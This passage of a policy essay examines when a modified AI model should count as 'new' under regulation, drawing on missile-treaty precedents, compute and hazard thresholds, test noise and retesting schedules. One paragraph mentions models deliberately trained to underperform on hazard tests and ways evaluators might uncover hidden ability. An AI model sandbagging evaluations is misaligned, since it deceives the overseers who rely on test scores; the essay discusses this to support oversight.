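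The natural point to freeze the baseline is when people begin to rely on a system for real work. For a missile that meant deployment, but for an AI model it may come well before public release, because the developer can use the model internally to write code or run experiments. Amodei wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. If the freeze came only at public release, a company could use an untested model for months by describing it as unfinished.

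Russia called the RS-24 a "prototype" for a long time, which shows how useful it can be to call a system unfinished. An AI rule could limit how long a model can be called a prototype and how it can be used during that time, for example to 90 days (an arbitrary figure) and to testing only.

The frozen record should include a hash of the weights so inspectors can confirm that the tested model is the one in use. SALT II needed a band of five percent around each missile's values partly because no two missiles or measurements are exactly alike. Copies of a model can be identical, so the rule needs a tolerance only for deliberate changes and test errors. The rule should also specify the tools, prompts and run-time compute for each test.

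### Who decides?

Neither treaty had a neutral judge, and under START the missile owner's figure for throw-weight applied during a dispute. An agreement between countries on AI models would have the same problem. A rule within one country would mostly avoid it, because a regulator can decide whether a model is new and a court can review that decision.

In practice, it matters more what happens during a dispute. Under MIRI's draft, a training run above 10²² FLOP can't begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. Either side can refuse, so delay favors the objector, which is the opposite of how START worked. A companion draft, *Article IV* from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval. The agency can extend that period any number of times, but the country can appeal.

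The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out a similar issue in an American framework that would require tests before release. The government evaluator, CAISI, could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. If calling a model new only means that it must be tested, a reasonable default is to treat a disputed model as new until someone shows otherwise. Under a ban on new types, the same default would let one government halt the other's work by questioning whether it was new, which is probably why the Soviet Union and the United States would not have accepted it for missiles.

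Someone must also be able to change the thresholds. Daley notes that with better algorithms, a run within a compute limit can produce the outcome the limit was meant to prevent. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days in an emergency. To last longer, the change needs approval from an executive council, whose only initial members, the United States and China, each have a veto.

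Daley doubts that technical work alone can settle such questions, because governments must decide how much uncertainty they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete test ban and the United States asked for seven, and neither government based its number on seismology. Daley recommends joint trials of monitoring methods before either side commits to a position, and a panel trusted by both sides to assess sensitive results. If the two governments had done something similar for throw-weight before 1979, they might at least have agreed on what to measure on the SS-13.

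### "Models change all the time"

Some systems keep learning from their users, so they have no obvious versions to compare. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that unless someone defines which parts of a running system to track, a substantial modification becomes "unmeasurable by design". An agent's behavior may change because of new weights, what it has stored in memory, or which tools it can use.

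This is a good argument for defining the system carefully, but it doesn't rule out a threshold. Even if an agent changes continuously, its developer can save a copy every week and compare it with the last fully tested version. The comparison would need to include the agent's memory and tools as well as its weights, since any of them could change its hazard score. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warns that full procedures for every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI. A threshold avoids that because most weekly copies would fall below it and wouldn't need full procedures.

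### "Developers will stop just below the threshold"

Developers will probably keep some changes just below whatever threshold a rule sets. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that someone modifying a model could stop fine-tuning just short of a compute limit or restructure the training to use less compute. The Topol-M missile's throw-weight was 20 percent above the Topol's, when the threshold for a new type was 21 percent.

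However, staying just below a limit can be legitimate compliance, as when a driver goes 49 in a 50 zone. It becomes a problem if the developer can do it repeatedly or if the limit measures the wrong thing. Adding up all changes since the last full test addresses repetition, and the hazard criterion covers changes that use little compute.

A developer could also divide the work among several companies. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent is not allowed to do. Regulators could close this gap by adding up all the compute used on a model and its predecessors, regardless of who used it. The EU's guidelines leave open whether to count compute this way. Doing so would require each modifier to pass its records on to the next, which is realistic for commercial firms but much less so for anonymous users of published weights.

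### "The tests are too noisy"

A hazard test samples a limited number of tasks, so an unchanged model may score higher by luck. The size of this error depends mainly on the number of tasks. Suppose evaluators know that the baseline's true score is exactly 24 percent, and they call a version new if it scores at least five percentage points higher. Each version attempts its own random sample of tasks.

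| Tasks in the test | Chance that an unchanged model counts as new | Chance of missing a true ten-point increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 15% |
| 400 | 1% | 2% |

With 400 tasks and weekly versions, an unchanged model would undergo an unnecessary full assessment about once every two years. That seems tolerable, but the same error rate would be much harder to accept if every false alarm led to an accusation that a government had broken a treaty. Evaluators could reduce false alarms further by repeating the test with new tasks before ordering a full assessment.

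The limit should be lower than the increase that regulators worry about. If they set it at ten points, they would miss a true ten-point increase about half the time.

Adding tasks to a test does not help if the test fails to bring out what the model can do. The AI Futures Project notes that developers might deliberately train a model to underperform. It suggests that evaluators fine-tune the model on the relevant tasks, which may reveal hidden ability, and that automated auditors search the developer's research for signs of such training. Neither method would reveal every ability that a user might later find.

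### "Strict rules will discourage safety fixes"

Suppose a developer finds that its model helps users write malicious software. If fixing the flaw makes the model count as new and triggers two months of tests, the developer may leave the flaw in place or rely on a less effective filter instead. SALT II dealt with a comparable problem by exempting lighter loads, but only when the missile's owner removed particular items.

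An exemption for safety fixes should be similarly narrow and should depend on the fix's measured effect, because a developer could describe almost any update as a safety fix. The developer could release a fix at once if a short test showed that the hazard score had not risen and that the other safeguards still worked, then run the full tests later. The fix would still count toward the total since the last full test, so a long series of fixes could not add up to an untested model.

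Other industries already sort changes by risk. Williams and colleagues describe how European drug regulators let companies make minor changes to a medicine by notifying them, but require approval before major ones. Aviation authorities certify a modification based on its effect on the whole aircraft, and may require a new type certificate if the redesign is extensive. The FDA's advance plans for AI devices are another example. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the agency's guidance recommends that manufacturers record, but not implement, any modification that fails its preset criteria.

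MIRI's draft instead lets its technical body make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations. The body would also approve a set of small changes to a training procedure before the run begins. Both would help with planned work, but an urgent repair needs a rule that already applies when someone finds the flaw.

### Could regular retesting replace the label?

If evaluators tested every important model on a fixed schedule, nobody would have to decide whether a model was new. Anthropic's current policy and the EU's code of practice already rely partly on schedules. A schedule also covers cases that a definition of a changed model misses, such as a new prompting technique that makes an unchanged model more dangerous. New START offers some support, because the "new type" label mattered much less once inspectors could check each missile's actual warheads.

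The drawback is that if tests are six months apart, the fine-tuned model in the example could be in use for almost six months before evaluators noticed its hacking score, and for about three months on average if the timing was random. Someone could copy its weights in the meantime. Daley makes the same point about monitoring in general, writing that finding a prohibited run only after the model exists and has spread "provides information, not a warning".

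More frequent tests would shorten the gap but cost more. If ten developers each released a version every week, fully testing every version would take 520 assessments a year, while testing each developer's latest version every six months would take 20. A quick check of every version, with a full test when one crosses a threshold, would fall between the two. The schedule would then set the longest time a model could go without a full test, and the new-type rule could require one sooner.

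For high-risk AI systems, EU law already combines monitoring with a label, "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that providers must keep checking a deployed system for such modifications. When providers find a change, what they must do about it depends on whether the label applies.

The AI Futures Project would assess the company instead of each model. Independent assessors with access similar to an employee's would estimate the risk from all of a company's work over a coming period, and the government would set a limit, such as one percent existential risk per month. A company could change its models as often as it liked as long as it stayed under the limit. The group considers this the best approach in principle but warns that the estimates would be subjective and that companies would press assessors to lower them. The assessors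 would also need to know which changes were large enough to make their last estimate out of date.
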